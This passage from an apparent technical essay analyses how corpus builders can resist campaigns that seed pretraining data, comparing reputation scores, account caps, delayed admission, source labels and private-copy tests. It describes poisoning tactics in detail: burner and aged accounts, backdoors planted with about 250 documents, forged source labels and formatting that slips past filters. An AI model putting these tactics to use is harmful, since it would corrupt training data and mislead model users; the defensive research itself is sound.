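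The newcomer mean may also fail to exclude burners when they are a minority. Suppose 1,000 honest people open accounts in one month and publish one good post each, while a campaign adds 250 burners. Even if the builder identified every planted post in the sample, the newcomer mean would be 0.8, and any account whose post hadn't been checked or had passed the check would get in. The mean would be low enough for a threshold of 0.75 to exclude accounts with one good post only if the campaign added at least 356 burners, and the builder would then lose all 1,000 honest posts as well.

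Some penalty for newcomers is hard to avoid, but it doesn't have to be constant. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated file-sharing networks in which cheats could return under new names. They argue that any fixed policy toward strangers will be too harsh when most are honest or too generous when most are cheats. Their adaptive policy treated strangers according to how recent strangers had behaved. When members could see each other's records, this policy worked as well as always refusing strangers, until about 10% of the population was being replaced after every transaction.

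A builder could similarly recalculate the newcomer mean for each month and section. A wave of burner accounts in r/biohackers would then make it harder for new accounts to pass there, but not in r/homebakers. However, members of a file-sharing network find out quickly whether a stranger shares files, while a builder learns about new accounts only by checking their documents. A campaign could also flood a subreddit with obvious spam to keep honest newcomers' posts out of the corpus.

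### Lower confidence bounds

Another remedy is to rank accounts by the lowest plausible estimate of their quality, given their records. In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller compares a product with two positive ratings and no negative ones to a product with 100 positive ratings and one negative. An ordinary average ranks the first product higher, at 100% against 99%. Miller instead uses the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, which gives the first product a score of 0.34 and the second 0.95.

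For an account with n documents, all good, this lower bound is n / (n + 3.84). This is the shrinkage formula with a parent mean of zero and k = 3.84. Using the bound therefore means assuming the worst about a new account, then letting its score rise fairly quickly as it adds good documents.

The Wilson bound doesn't use any information from the parent. Miller's *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* gives a formula that starts with some assumed ratings and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. A builder could adapt it by starting with 20 assumed documents at the parent mean of 0.8 and subtracting 1.65 standard deviations.

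| Account's record | Shrunk toward 0.8 | Shrunk toward 0.3 | Wilson lower bound | Lower bound starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 document, bad | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 1 document, good | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 12 documents, all good | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 200 documents, 190 good | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Good documents in a row needed to reach 0.75 | 1 | 36 | 12 | 9 |

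Both lower bounds exclude accounts with one document, and both admit an honest newcomer sooner than the newcomer mean of 0.3 does. To get 250 burners past the threshold, a campaign must publish 2,250 good-looking posts under the bound that starts from 0.8, or 3,000 under the Wilson bound. A language model could write these quickly. If the builder's check doesn't recognise planted text, the planted posts would also count toward the total.

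The harm to honest writers depends on how much each one has published. By the calculation used earlier for a 20-page rule, at least 32% of Substack hosts had fewer than nine crawled pages, at least half had fewer than 12, and at least 84% had fewer than 36. Hosts below each cutoff would fail the corresponding rule even if all their pages were good.

### Delayed admission

Each of these rules requires more documents from an author, which someone who posts once will never supply. Delayed admission requires more time instead. The builder stores posts from little-known accounts, checks after some months whether the posts are still online, and adds those that are to the next corpus. This can admit a single post from an honest person who has no track record.

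Survival can be informative where people remove bad material. *Distilling Information Reliability and Source Trustworthiness from Digital Traces* (2016) uses it to rank the websites that Wikipedia editors cite, by the probability that someone removes a link to the site within six months. The ranking includes only websites with at least ten references, because the estimates would be unreliable for sites with fewer. A builder using delayed admission can avoid that limit by checking whether each post survived instead of scoring its author.

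Suppose moderators remove 60% of a campaign's posts within six months, along with 3% of honest newcomers' posts. Of 250 planted posts, 100 would reach the corpus, and the campaign would have to publish 625 to get 250 through. Honest newcomers' remaining posts would be delayed by six months, but they would lose far fewer posts than under any rule that excludes accounts with one document.

The builder has to revisit every stored page or get a list of deletions from the platform. Authors will have deleted some pages themselves, and the builder may not be able to tell these from pages that moderators removed. Leaving them out is probably right anyway, since their authors no longer want them online. On platforms without moderation, the delay would hold back honest posts without stopping planted ones.

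Delay also means that the newest text comes only from established accounts. If a builder admits those accounts immediately but holds new ones for six months, the corpus will lack reports from people who joined a forum in that time to describe a fault in a new product, while a company that had bought aged accounts could still describe the product as it liked. The delay would hinder a seller who needs to influence the next model before a product launch. It would matter much less to a government with a long-term aim, or to someone planting a backdoor, because a trigger phrase works just as well six months later.

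### When a good record lasts too long

Aged accounts pass all these tests because they have plenty of data. Suppose a campaign buys five accounts, each with 190 good documents out of 200, and uses each to publish 50 bad posts. Even if the builder correctly marks all 50 as bad, each account's score falls only to (190 + 16) / (250 + 20), or 0.76. Each account could publish 54 bad documents and still score above 0.75.

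Feldman and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations. When players kept each other's full histories, some built up a good reputation and then exploited it, others copied them, and cooperation eventually collapsed. Keeping only recent history, or giving it more weight, prevented this. Jøsang and Haller give recent ratings more weight by multiplying old ones by a fixed fraction after each period. If a builder halved the weight of old documents every year, an account with 200 documents that had been inactive for two years would count as having 50. The account could then publish only 14 bad documents before its score dropped below 0.75.

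Honest writers who take breaks would lose standing too. If the builder also used the newcomer mean of 0.3, an honest account with 190 good documents out of 200 would fall below the threshold after three quiet years. It would be better to handle planted posts the builder has identified separately than to average them with the rest of the record. Two or three confirmed plants are enough reason to stop admitting new posts from the account until someone has reviewed it, however many good posts came before.

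## Turning a score into a training decision

A builder can act on a bad score by suspending an account's new posts. More generally, the builder can drop the text, change how often training uses it, cap how much one unit contributes, or keep the text and label its source.

| Use of the score | Unit it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the text | The smallest unit with enough evidence for a firm decision | Honest text in the same unit goes too, and a campaign only has to stay above the threshold |
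| Change how often training samples it | A unit whose score shows degrees of trust | Some planted text remains, and a score that is too high repeats it |
| Cap each unit's contribution | A unit that costs money or effort to create | Many small identities each stay under the cap |
| Label the source | A unit whose name survives text extraction and appears often enough to learn from | The model may treat all authors under one label alike |

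Dropping text turns every score into a yes-or-no decision. A threshold of 0.75 keeps all the text from an account that scores 0.76 and removes all the text from one that scores 0.74, although a single document could cause that difference. Dropping is suited to cases with strong evidence, such as an account with several documents confirmed as planted.

Sampling doubtful text at a lower rate is often worse than admitting or rejecting all of it. In the earlier example of a unit with P planted and H honest documents, admitting everything causes a harm of aP and rejecting everything causes a harm of bH. If the builder samples the unit at a rate w between 0 and 1, the harm is w × aP + (1 − w) × bH. That always falls between aP and bH, so admitting or rejecting the whole unit, whichever causes less harm, does at least as well.

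A partial rate makes more sense when harm doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of planted text. Backdoors may work this way, since 250 documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and 100 were not. Halving the rate for a platform with 200 planted documents would leave about 100, though a campaign that expected this could publish twice as much.

It is safer to let reputation lower a document's sampling rate but never raise it. If a builder repeats the best documents seven times, as in Olmo 3's example curve, 36 planted documents with high scores would appear 252 times, though they would probably teach a model less than 252 different documents would.

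### Caps by site and by account

If the builder picks documents at random, a cap on a whole site removes the same share of honest and planted documents on average. To get an average of n planted documents past a cap of C documents on a platform with H honest ones, a campaign has to publish nH / (C − n) documents, and one account can publish them all.

Site caps also leave most sites unaffected. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) report that the 0.2% of hosts in the DCLM corpus with roughly 1,000 or more documents each hold 41.6% of its data. A cap of 1,000 documents per host would therefore remove documents from the big platforms but not from the other 99.8% of hosts, including any that a campaign had set up.

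With a cap of c documents per account, publishing more than c documents from one account doesn't help a campaign. Getting n documents into the training data takes n / c accounts, so the campaign's cost grows with the number of accounts it needs.

How much honest writing a cap removes depends on how much more some people write than others. Suitable figures for the big platforms are scarce, but *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives them for 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron. Senders wrote 13.2 emails on average, the median was two, and one sender wrote 5,049. The table shows how many of these emails could survive each cap. It also shows the cost of a 250-document campaign at $0.10 per account, the average cost of verification with a British phone number, and at $40 per aged account.

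| Cap per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $40 each | Enron emails kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | $25 | $10,000 | 8% |
| 2 | 125 | $12.50 | $5,000 | At most 15% |
| 5 | 50 | $5 | $2,000 | At most 27% |
| 10 | 25 | $2.50 | $1,000 | At most 45% |

A strict cap discards a lot of text, all of it from the most active writers, but the model may lose less usefulness than the amount of discarded text suggests. Chua and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on different numbers of emails per sender and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. Without any privacy protection, perplexity was 19.53 with ten emails per sender and only slightly worse, at 19.88, with five, but it rose to 23.00 with two. They don't give a result without a cap, so the full loss from capping is unknown.

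When the builder keeps only some documents from each account, choosing them at random from the account's whole history works best against aged accounts. Suppose a campaign adds 50 planted posts to an account with 200 honest ones. A random five would include one planted post on average, so getting 250 planted posts into the data would take about 250 such accounts, or $10,000 at $40 each, unless the campaign flooded them with posts. In most of the privacy tests on the Enron emails, keeping each sender's longest emails gave slightly better results than a random choice, but campaigns could exploit that rule on Reddit by writing long posts.

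Burner accounts with one post each stay under any per-account cap. The builder can limit them by making all new accounts share a quota. If 1,000 honest newcomers and 250 burners each post once, a shared quota of 500 would admit about 100 planted posts and 400 honest ones. This limits the campaign but also discards 60% of the honest newcomers' posts.

### The unit in differential privacy

Privacy researchers face a similar choice of unit. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can affect the result of a computation, such as a trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one unit. A training method M satisfies the definition, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible results:

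Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing the unit barely changes the probability of any result. The unit is one text in record-level privacy and everything from one user in user-level privacy.

Record-level privacy protects prolific users less. By the simplest calculation, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a user with k records. If ε is 1, the multiplier e^ε is about 2.7 for one record and about 22,000 for ten. Chua and colleagues used a tighter calculation for their training method, but the guarantee still weakens as k grows.

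They also tested a method that treats each user as the unit during training. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a batch of users at random.
2. Take a few records from each user and average their gradients, the changes to the model that those records call for.
3. If a user's average gradient is larger than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit.
4. Average the results across users, add random noise and update the model.

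Someone with 5,049 emails then has no more influence on a training step than someone with one. This is like a per-account cap, except that it limits the effect on the model instead of the number of documents.

User-level differential privacy is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Chua and colleagues counted each email sender as a user, so one person with two addresses would count as two. A campaign with 250 accounts counts as 250 users, which weakens the guarantee for the whole campaign from ε to 250ε. With ε at 1, the bound on the campaign's influence is useless. The unit also depends on what the data records. One of their datasets, of book summaries, had no author names, so they treated each book as a user.

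The noise also raises perplexity. With ten emails per sender and privacy based on capping each sender's records, perplexity rose from 19.53 without noise to 28.51 with ε at 8 and 35.23 with ε at 1. A corpus builder concerned about planted text but not privacy could limit each account's gradient and leave out the noise. That gives no formal guarantee, but it still limits each account's influence on each training step. The training software would need to know which account wrote each text and handle each account's gradient separately, which would be slow at pretraining scale.

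### Labelling the source

A builder can also put a label before each document and let the model learn how informative the label is, instead of removing doubtful text or limiting its influence. Gao and colleagues tested this with a method called Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo). For the first 90% of training, each document is preceded by a line with its host name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model learns to predict the document but not the label. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses documents without labels so that the model also works when no label is given.

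A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of labelled documents, averaged 56.7 on ten sets of questions, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so labelling saved a third of the data. Training on only the 70% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest gave 56.0. Labelling therefore did better than dropping documents on this test, but the same classifier had already filtered the corpus, so a second round of dropping had less to gain.

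*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) tested labelling training documents with their full web addresses, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with these labels on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. The benefit appeared only when each test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the addresses made almost no difference (the scores were 46.9 and 46.7). Labels for quality or for topic and format didn't help, and adding a quality label to the address removed the address's benefit.

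*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) used the same set-up with more kinds of label. The table shows its results beside MeCo's. The two columns use different tests and training data, so results are comparable only within a column.

| Label before each document | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 | 47.7 |
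| Host name | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| The rest of the address, after the host | Not tested | 46.9 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 | Not tested |
| A random code for each host | 56.7 | Not tested |
| Topic in a language model's own words | 56.6 | 47.3 (topic and format) |
| One of 576 combinations of topic and format | Not tested | 46.7 |
| Quality on a scale of three levels | Not tested | 46.6 |
| Quality to one decimal place | Not tested | 47.3 |

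In MeCo's tests, host names did about as well as full addresses, and address endings alone did worse. In the November tests, neither the host nor the rest of the address alone did as well as both together, which suggests they carry complementary information. Fan and colleagues suggest that the host often indicates a page's format and quality, while the rest indicates its topic.

Developers have also used labels outside small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a released model, describes starting each pretraining text with its content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) tests address, country and continent labels, which are meant to help models answer questions whose answers vary by place.

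### Why the studies disagree

The May and November studies reach different conclusions about quality and topic labels, but their measurements don't conflict. The November study has the same figures for coarse labels as the May study and adds results for finer ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that fine detail makes a label useful. The coarse quality label had only three values because the dataset had already excluded pages with low scores, while the version with one decimal place had about 26.

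The number of categories can't fully explain this, though. The coarse topic and format labels had 576 possible combinations and didn't help, while 26 levels of quality did. Another reason a free-form topic written by a language model may help is that it can include words from the document.

Chance may also explain part of the finer labels' advantage, which was only 0.6 points. The November study averages three runs for each label that beat ordinary training, but apparently uses a single run for ordinary training and for the coarse labels.

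It is also unclear how well MeCo's result carries over to other data. When Fan and colleagues tried the method in May, it scored no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software could explain the difference in results. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, although they estimate that results would vary little between runs.

### Labels that a campaign can write

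A platform's users choose parts of their own addresses. A campaign could publish at a Substack address such as medical-facts.substack.com, or put a reassuring phrase in a post's title so that it appears in the URL. That wording might affect a model trained with labels. When Gao and colleagues put made-up addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com before test questions, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. On one set of common-sense questions without worked examples, the model scored 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

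Random codes would prevent this, because a code marks which documents share a source without showing the source's name. In MeCo's test, they scored as well as real host names. A builder could also use codes for accounts, which would keep usernames out of the labels, but none of these studies labelled accounts.

A campaign could also forge a label inside a document. MeCo's labels are ordinary text, so a planted article could include a line that looks like Wikipedia's label, followed by a false claim. Fan and colleagues instead enclosed their labels in two special markers, which is safer as long as the builder's software prevents crawled text from producing them.

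*Steerable by Design* (2026) goes further and gives the model its labels through a separate channel that the text can't write to. The paper explains the advantage with a formula. Without a label, a model has to infer the source f from the text so far, and its prediction for the next word is an average over the possible sources:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, f) × p(f | text)

Whoever writes the text can therefore influence what the model infers about the source. A few sentences in the style of Reddit could push the model towards predicting Reddit-like text. If the source is a separate input, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text. The formula describes how a trained model makes predictions, so it doesn't show that labels reduce what a model learns from planted text.

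### Do models learn which sources are reliable?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They invented aliases for famous people and wrote definitions stating, for example, that xyz is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", while those with the unreliable tag never did.

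They then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but left out the questions. The new definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from the reliable source without being told which source to prefer.

When each tag was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition agreed with the other data. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. An aged account with 190 good documents out of 200 has the same 95% record as the reliable tag. If pretraining works in a similar way, labelling accounts could help a campaign that buys such accounts to plant false text.

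In one test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the result reversed when they combined the two stages of training. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that a model will learn less from a newcomer whose label it has never seen.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labels had a much larger effect on how much a model remembers. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was useful, with each fact appearing 100 times in training. The rest was junk about 100 million other people, who rarely appeared more than once. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and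 Li suggest that domain names would work the same way across a whole corpus.

However, "useful" here means repeated, whether true or false, so a campaign that stated the same false claims 100 times under one label would look like a useful source. The token also marked the useful documents perfectly, which a platform's name can't do.

Agreement with other text can mislead a model too. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a model on conflicting biographies attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. The model showed almost no preference when the same number of other texts supported each group, but when most of them supported one group, it came to prefer that group's claims, even about people those texts didn't mention. A campaign could exploit this by publishing supporting text under other names until its main source seemed to agree with the majority.

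More recent work has mostly tested sources named in a prompt, so it shows how finished models use source information but not how they learn it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved substantially towards the answer of a predictor that the prompt described as right 0% of the time.

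*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that someone could exploit this to make false content look trustworthy. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that Learn2Discern, a recent benchmark of source trust, also raises the problem of sources that are reliable about some claims but not others.

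### One label for millions of authors

None of the labelling studies measured resistance to planted text. MeCo and the two studies by Fan and colleagues measured how quickly models improve on standard tests, and Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge models store. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest by including false definitions, but they used small artificial datasets and fine-tuning.

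Host labels also carry the site-level error into the model. MeCo would label every Reddit thread www.reddit.com. On the example platform, 9,800 honest documents and 200 planted ones would likewise share one label. A model that learned to treat that label as a sign of reliability would be right for 98% of the documents, but it might absorb the planted ones more readily than it would without labels. On a platform full of spam, it might learn less from the honest writers' documents. Either mistake would be harder to correct than a score in a table, because the builder would have to retrain the model.

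Full addresses would separate accounts on Medium and owners on GitHub, but Reddit's thread addresses would still identify only the subreddit. The builder could add a code for each account, but most accounts have too few documents for a model to learn anything about them. Those accounts could share a label such as "new account in r/homebakers", much as shrinkage gives them a group's average. Li and colleagues found that a model could learn to prefer certain volumes of a single invented newspaper based on whether the volume number was above or below 1,000, so a label that includes an account's age might work. But adding more labels can also hurt, as happened when the May study combined addresses with quality scores.

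If a method like MeCo leaves source labels off the last 10% of training and a campaign's 2,500 documents are spread evenly across training, the model will train on 250 of them without labels. The builder can reduce this risk by taking the unlabelled portion only from sources with strong records, though that portion would then include little work by new writers.

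## Testing a scheme against a seeding campaign

Researchers have tested few of these rules against planted text, so a corpus builder has to do most of the testing. The builder can find the worst weaknesses with simple arithmetic before writing any software, then try the finished pipeline on a private copy of a crawl.

### A comparison on paper

In this illustrative example, a platform holds one million honest documents, and four separate campaigns each plant 1,000 items there. The first campaign uses a single new account, the second uses 1,000 burner accounts, and the third uses 20 aged accounts that post 50 items each. The fourth opens 1,000 new accounts and uses each to post one comment on a page by a different trusted author.

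The builder is considering four rules:

- **Half sample:** accept the whole site and keep a random half of its documents.
- **Moderated communities:** accept only text from communities with active moderators. Assume that the moderators remove 10% of planted items before the crawl, and that 30% of honest documents are in other communities.
- **History and cap:** accept only accounts with a year's history, and at most five documents from each. Assume that 40% of honest documents come from accounts without that history, and that a comment counts as part of the page owner's document.
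- **Quality classifier:** keep the 47% of documents that a classifier passes, whether planted or honest.

The 10% is close to an estimate for Reddit. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* that moderators of 97 popular subreddits removed about 5% of the comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016–17, and about 11% in December 2020. Most of those comments were insults or slurs, so the rate for covert advertisements could be quite different. The 47% is the share of pages with planted comments that passed the quality filter in Graf and colleagues' tests. Under the other three rules, the example assumes that nobody removes planted items before the crawl.

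| Rule | One new account | 1,000 burners | 20 aged accounts | Comments on trusted pages | Honest documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half sample | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Moderated communities | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 30% |
| History and cap | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 40%, plus what the cap removes |
| Quality classifier | 470 | 470 | 470 | 470 | 53% |

The half sample and the classifier remove planted and honest text in equal proportion, so planted items stay at about 0.1% of what remains. The classifier may improve the corpus in other ways, but against these campaigns it does no better than removing documents at random. Accepting only moderated communities removes the smallest share of honest text, but it raises the planted share to 0.13% because it keeps 90% of planted items and only 70% of honest documents.

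Only the history rule keeps any campaign below 250 items, the number that was enough to create a backdoor in the experiments described earlier, but it is also the only rule that admits every planted comment.

The history rule probably loses well over 40% of honest documents. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected posts from 25 subreddits about AI. Of 175,246 authors, 73% had posted only once, and by the paper's counts they wrote about 38% of the posts that remained after cleaning. A cap of five would remove roughly another 8% to 27% of the posts. If the example platform were similar, the history rule would lose between 48% and 67% of honest documents, possibly more than any other rule. This estimate is rough because someone who posted once in these subreddits may have a long record elsewhere on Reddit.

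### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| New assumption | New result | What changes in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators remove 60% of planted items | Moderated communities: 400 from each campaign | This rule now beats the half sample and the classifier against every campaign |
| Moderators ban an account the first time they catch it | Moderated communities: about 9 from the new account, 179 from the aged accounts and 900 from each of the others | It beats the half sample and the classifier against the new account and the aged accounts |
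| The campaign has 200 aged accounts with five items each | History and cap: 1,000 from the aged accounts | It goes from best to worst against aged accounts |
| The commenter's own history counts, not the page owner's | History and cap: no planted comments | It goes from worst to best against comments |
| The classifier passes 43% of planted items and 11% of honest documents | Quality classifier: 430 from each campaign, with 89% of honest documents lost | It now loses the most honest text |
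| Accounts without a year's history write only 10% of honest documents | History and cap: 10% lost, plus what the cap removes | It may now lose the least honest text |

The effect of bans depends on how long an account lasts. If moderators have a 10% chance of catching each item, an account gets about nine items through on average before they catch one. Bans don't affect burner accounts, which post only once.

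Each aged account adds five items, so a campaign would need 94 of them to get as many items past the history rule as past the classifier. At $40 each, they would cost $3,760.

The change to the classifier's pass rates is based on a real test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the DCLM corpus's classifier on output from Poison Fountain, the service that gives AI crawlers faulty text and code. They found that 42.6% of the text scored above the classifier's threshold, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from an unfiltered crawl. Most of the Poison Fountain text was written like technical documentation.

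If text extraction keeps the usernames, the builder can choose whose history to use when judging a comment. But using the commenter's history would also exclude honest comments from new accounts.

### Running the test on a private copy

Posting test items on a live platform would be more realistic but would deceive its users. In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Their invented personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment.

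The live test did produce information that a private one can't. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting. But according to the same report, the moderators didn't object to an OpenAI study that used an offline archive of the subreddit. Another reason for a corpus builder to avoid live tests is that other companies' crawlers would collect the planted text, and nobody could take it back.

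A private test could work like this:

1. Copy the raw pages from part of the platform, along with any account records, to storage that no real training job can read.
2. Write harmless text about invented things, with a different invented subject for each campaign shape.
3. Insert the text into the raw pages before text extraction, and add matching account records. Keep a separate log of where each item went.
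4. Match each planted item with an honest document of the same kind, length and section.
5. Run the pipeline and count the surviving planted and honest documents after every stage.
6. Search the real corpus for the invented subjects to confirm that nothing leaked.

Most test items should differ in wording, because a campaign with a language model can easily vary its text. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) added 25 differently worded passages about an invented dish to a sample of the Dolma corpus, and deduplication caught none of them. When they used 25 identical passages on another subject, a filter for exact matches removed about half. A few test items should be identical, to check that deduplication works.

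Invented details can also serve as serial numbers. With ten countries, ten meats and ten vegetables, a builder can give each of 1,000 items its own combination. The builder could then often identify an item even after a language model had paraphrased it, whereas paraphrasing would destroy a random code.

### Why the test needs honest documents too

A low survival rate for planted text can be misleading. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text, real technical documentation and unfiltered web pages through reproductions of three filtering pipelines, including the one for C4, an older web corpus from Google. The table gives the share of each kind of text that survived.

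| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The FineWeb pipeline removed 87% of the planted text but an even larger share of real documentation, mainly through a rule that most words must contain a letter. A builder who measured only the planted text would not see that the pipeline was reacting to format. A campaign that wrote ordinary prose could avoid the rule.

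The same problem occurred with code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found errors such as broken logic in about two-thirds of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files.

Small changes in format can greatly affect how much text survives filtering. The researchers also tested nonsense text of the kind that some website owners use to trap crawlers in endless generated pages. The share of these pages that survived the FineWeb pipeline rose from 16.4% to 91.9% when their paragraphs ended with punctuation. A builder should therefore test each planted item in several formats before trusting a low survival rate.

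The number of test items limits what the builder can conclude. If none of 1,000 planted items survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A campaign that published 100,000 items might get 300 through. An early filter can also remove so many items that too few remain to test the later filters, so the builder should insert fresh items before each later filter as well as at the start.

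One case suggests that tests like this predict what happens in real corpora. Common Crawl had captured pages from Nepenthes, one of the crawler traps, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that about 3% of a set of these archived pages survived their copy of the FineWeb pipeline. They then searched the part of the published FineWeb corpus that came from two earlier crawls, which had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. At a 3% survival rate, about one should have survived, and they found one. This also confirms that text made to obstruct AI crawlers has reached a released training corpus.

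### Testing what a model learns

To test whether a source label or a lower sampling rate reduces what a model learns, a builder can train two small models on the private copy, one with the scheme and one without, and compare how well each has learned the invented facts. Counting the surviving documents can't measure this effect.

Cui and colleagues measured this with a model's loss, which is lower when the model finds a text more predictable. They compared the loss on the planted fact with the losses on 1,000 altered versions, such as one in which Heritage Pie comes from France:

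z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the altered versions) / standard deviation of those losses

A score below −1.7 is good evidence that the model learned the planted version. Models with 160 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, reached that level with 256 planted documents, regardless of document length. If a labelling scheme works, the score should be closer to zero with labels than without them. For this test, documents about the same subject should agree on the details, unlike the serial-numbered items.

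The builder can also vary how often each planted document appears, to see how much damage repetition does. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages between one and 256 times and still changed only 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Small models may not behave like large ones, but a scheme that makes no difference in a small model needs more evidence before anyone relies on it.

### Who loses text

A single figure for honest loss can hide large differences between groups of writers. Researchers have audited several corpus filters for such differences, but mostly filters for quality, language and offensive content rather than source reputation.

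*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the pages on which people and organisations describe themselves to test ten filters on 10.3 million websites, grouped by topic, occupation and region. When a classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites. A language filter removed English pages associated with East Asia 2.4 times as often as those associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages also contained another language and because the filter misread names.

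In Lucy and colleagues' audit, a common set of quality rules removed a smaller share of individuals' pages (25.9%) than of organisations' (28.3%), although the researchers had expected filters to favour organisations. This is encouraging for bloggers, but the individuals in the audit had websites with a page about themselves, so the result may not apply to people who post once on a forum.

Filters for offensive text can flag text that people would keep, and can flag mentions of some groups more often than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. Among these, a blocklist of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they reviewed, but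 that sample was chosen to include many disagreements between systems, so the share across a whole corpus may be different.

Other audits cover dialect and subject matter. *Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluates how 16 filters affect African American Language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filters based on Wikipedia can remove minority dialects and languages with little text online. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that filters based on similarity to chosen documents removed 11% to 45% of the mentions of named entities it tracked, yet most toxic text survived quality filtering.

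Rules against propaganda can also remove honest text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the builders of a European language model tried to exclude state propaganda by grouping Russian documents by topic and removing groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, probably including text by historians, opponents of the war and gay Russians. The builders also removed sources with more than four subdomains. If "subdomains" means host names under one domain, the rule would exclude Substack, Blogspot and many universities.

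None of these audits sorted text by how new its author was, so the nearest evidence comes from moderation. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) studied accounts that people had openly described as temporary, using records from 340 subreddits in 2019. Posts and comments from these accounts had 71.5% higher odds of removal than those from other accounts. Guo and Caine checked the 48 removed items and found that all of them had broken a rule. They also cite a finding that people use 96% of such accounts three times or fewer, so nearly all of them would fail a history requirement.

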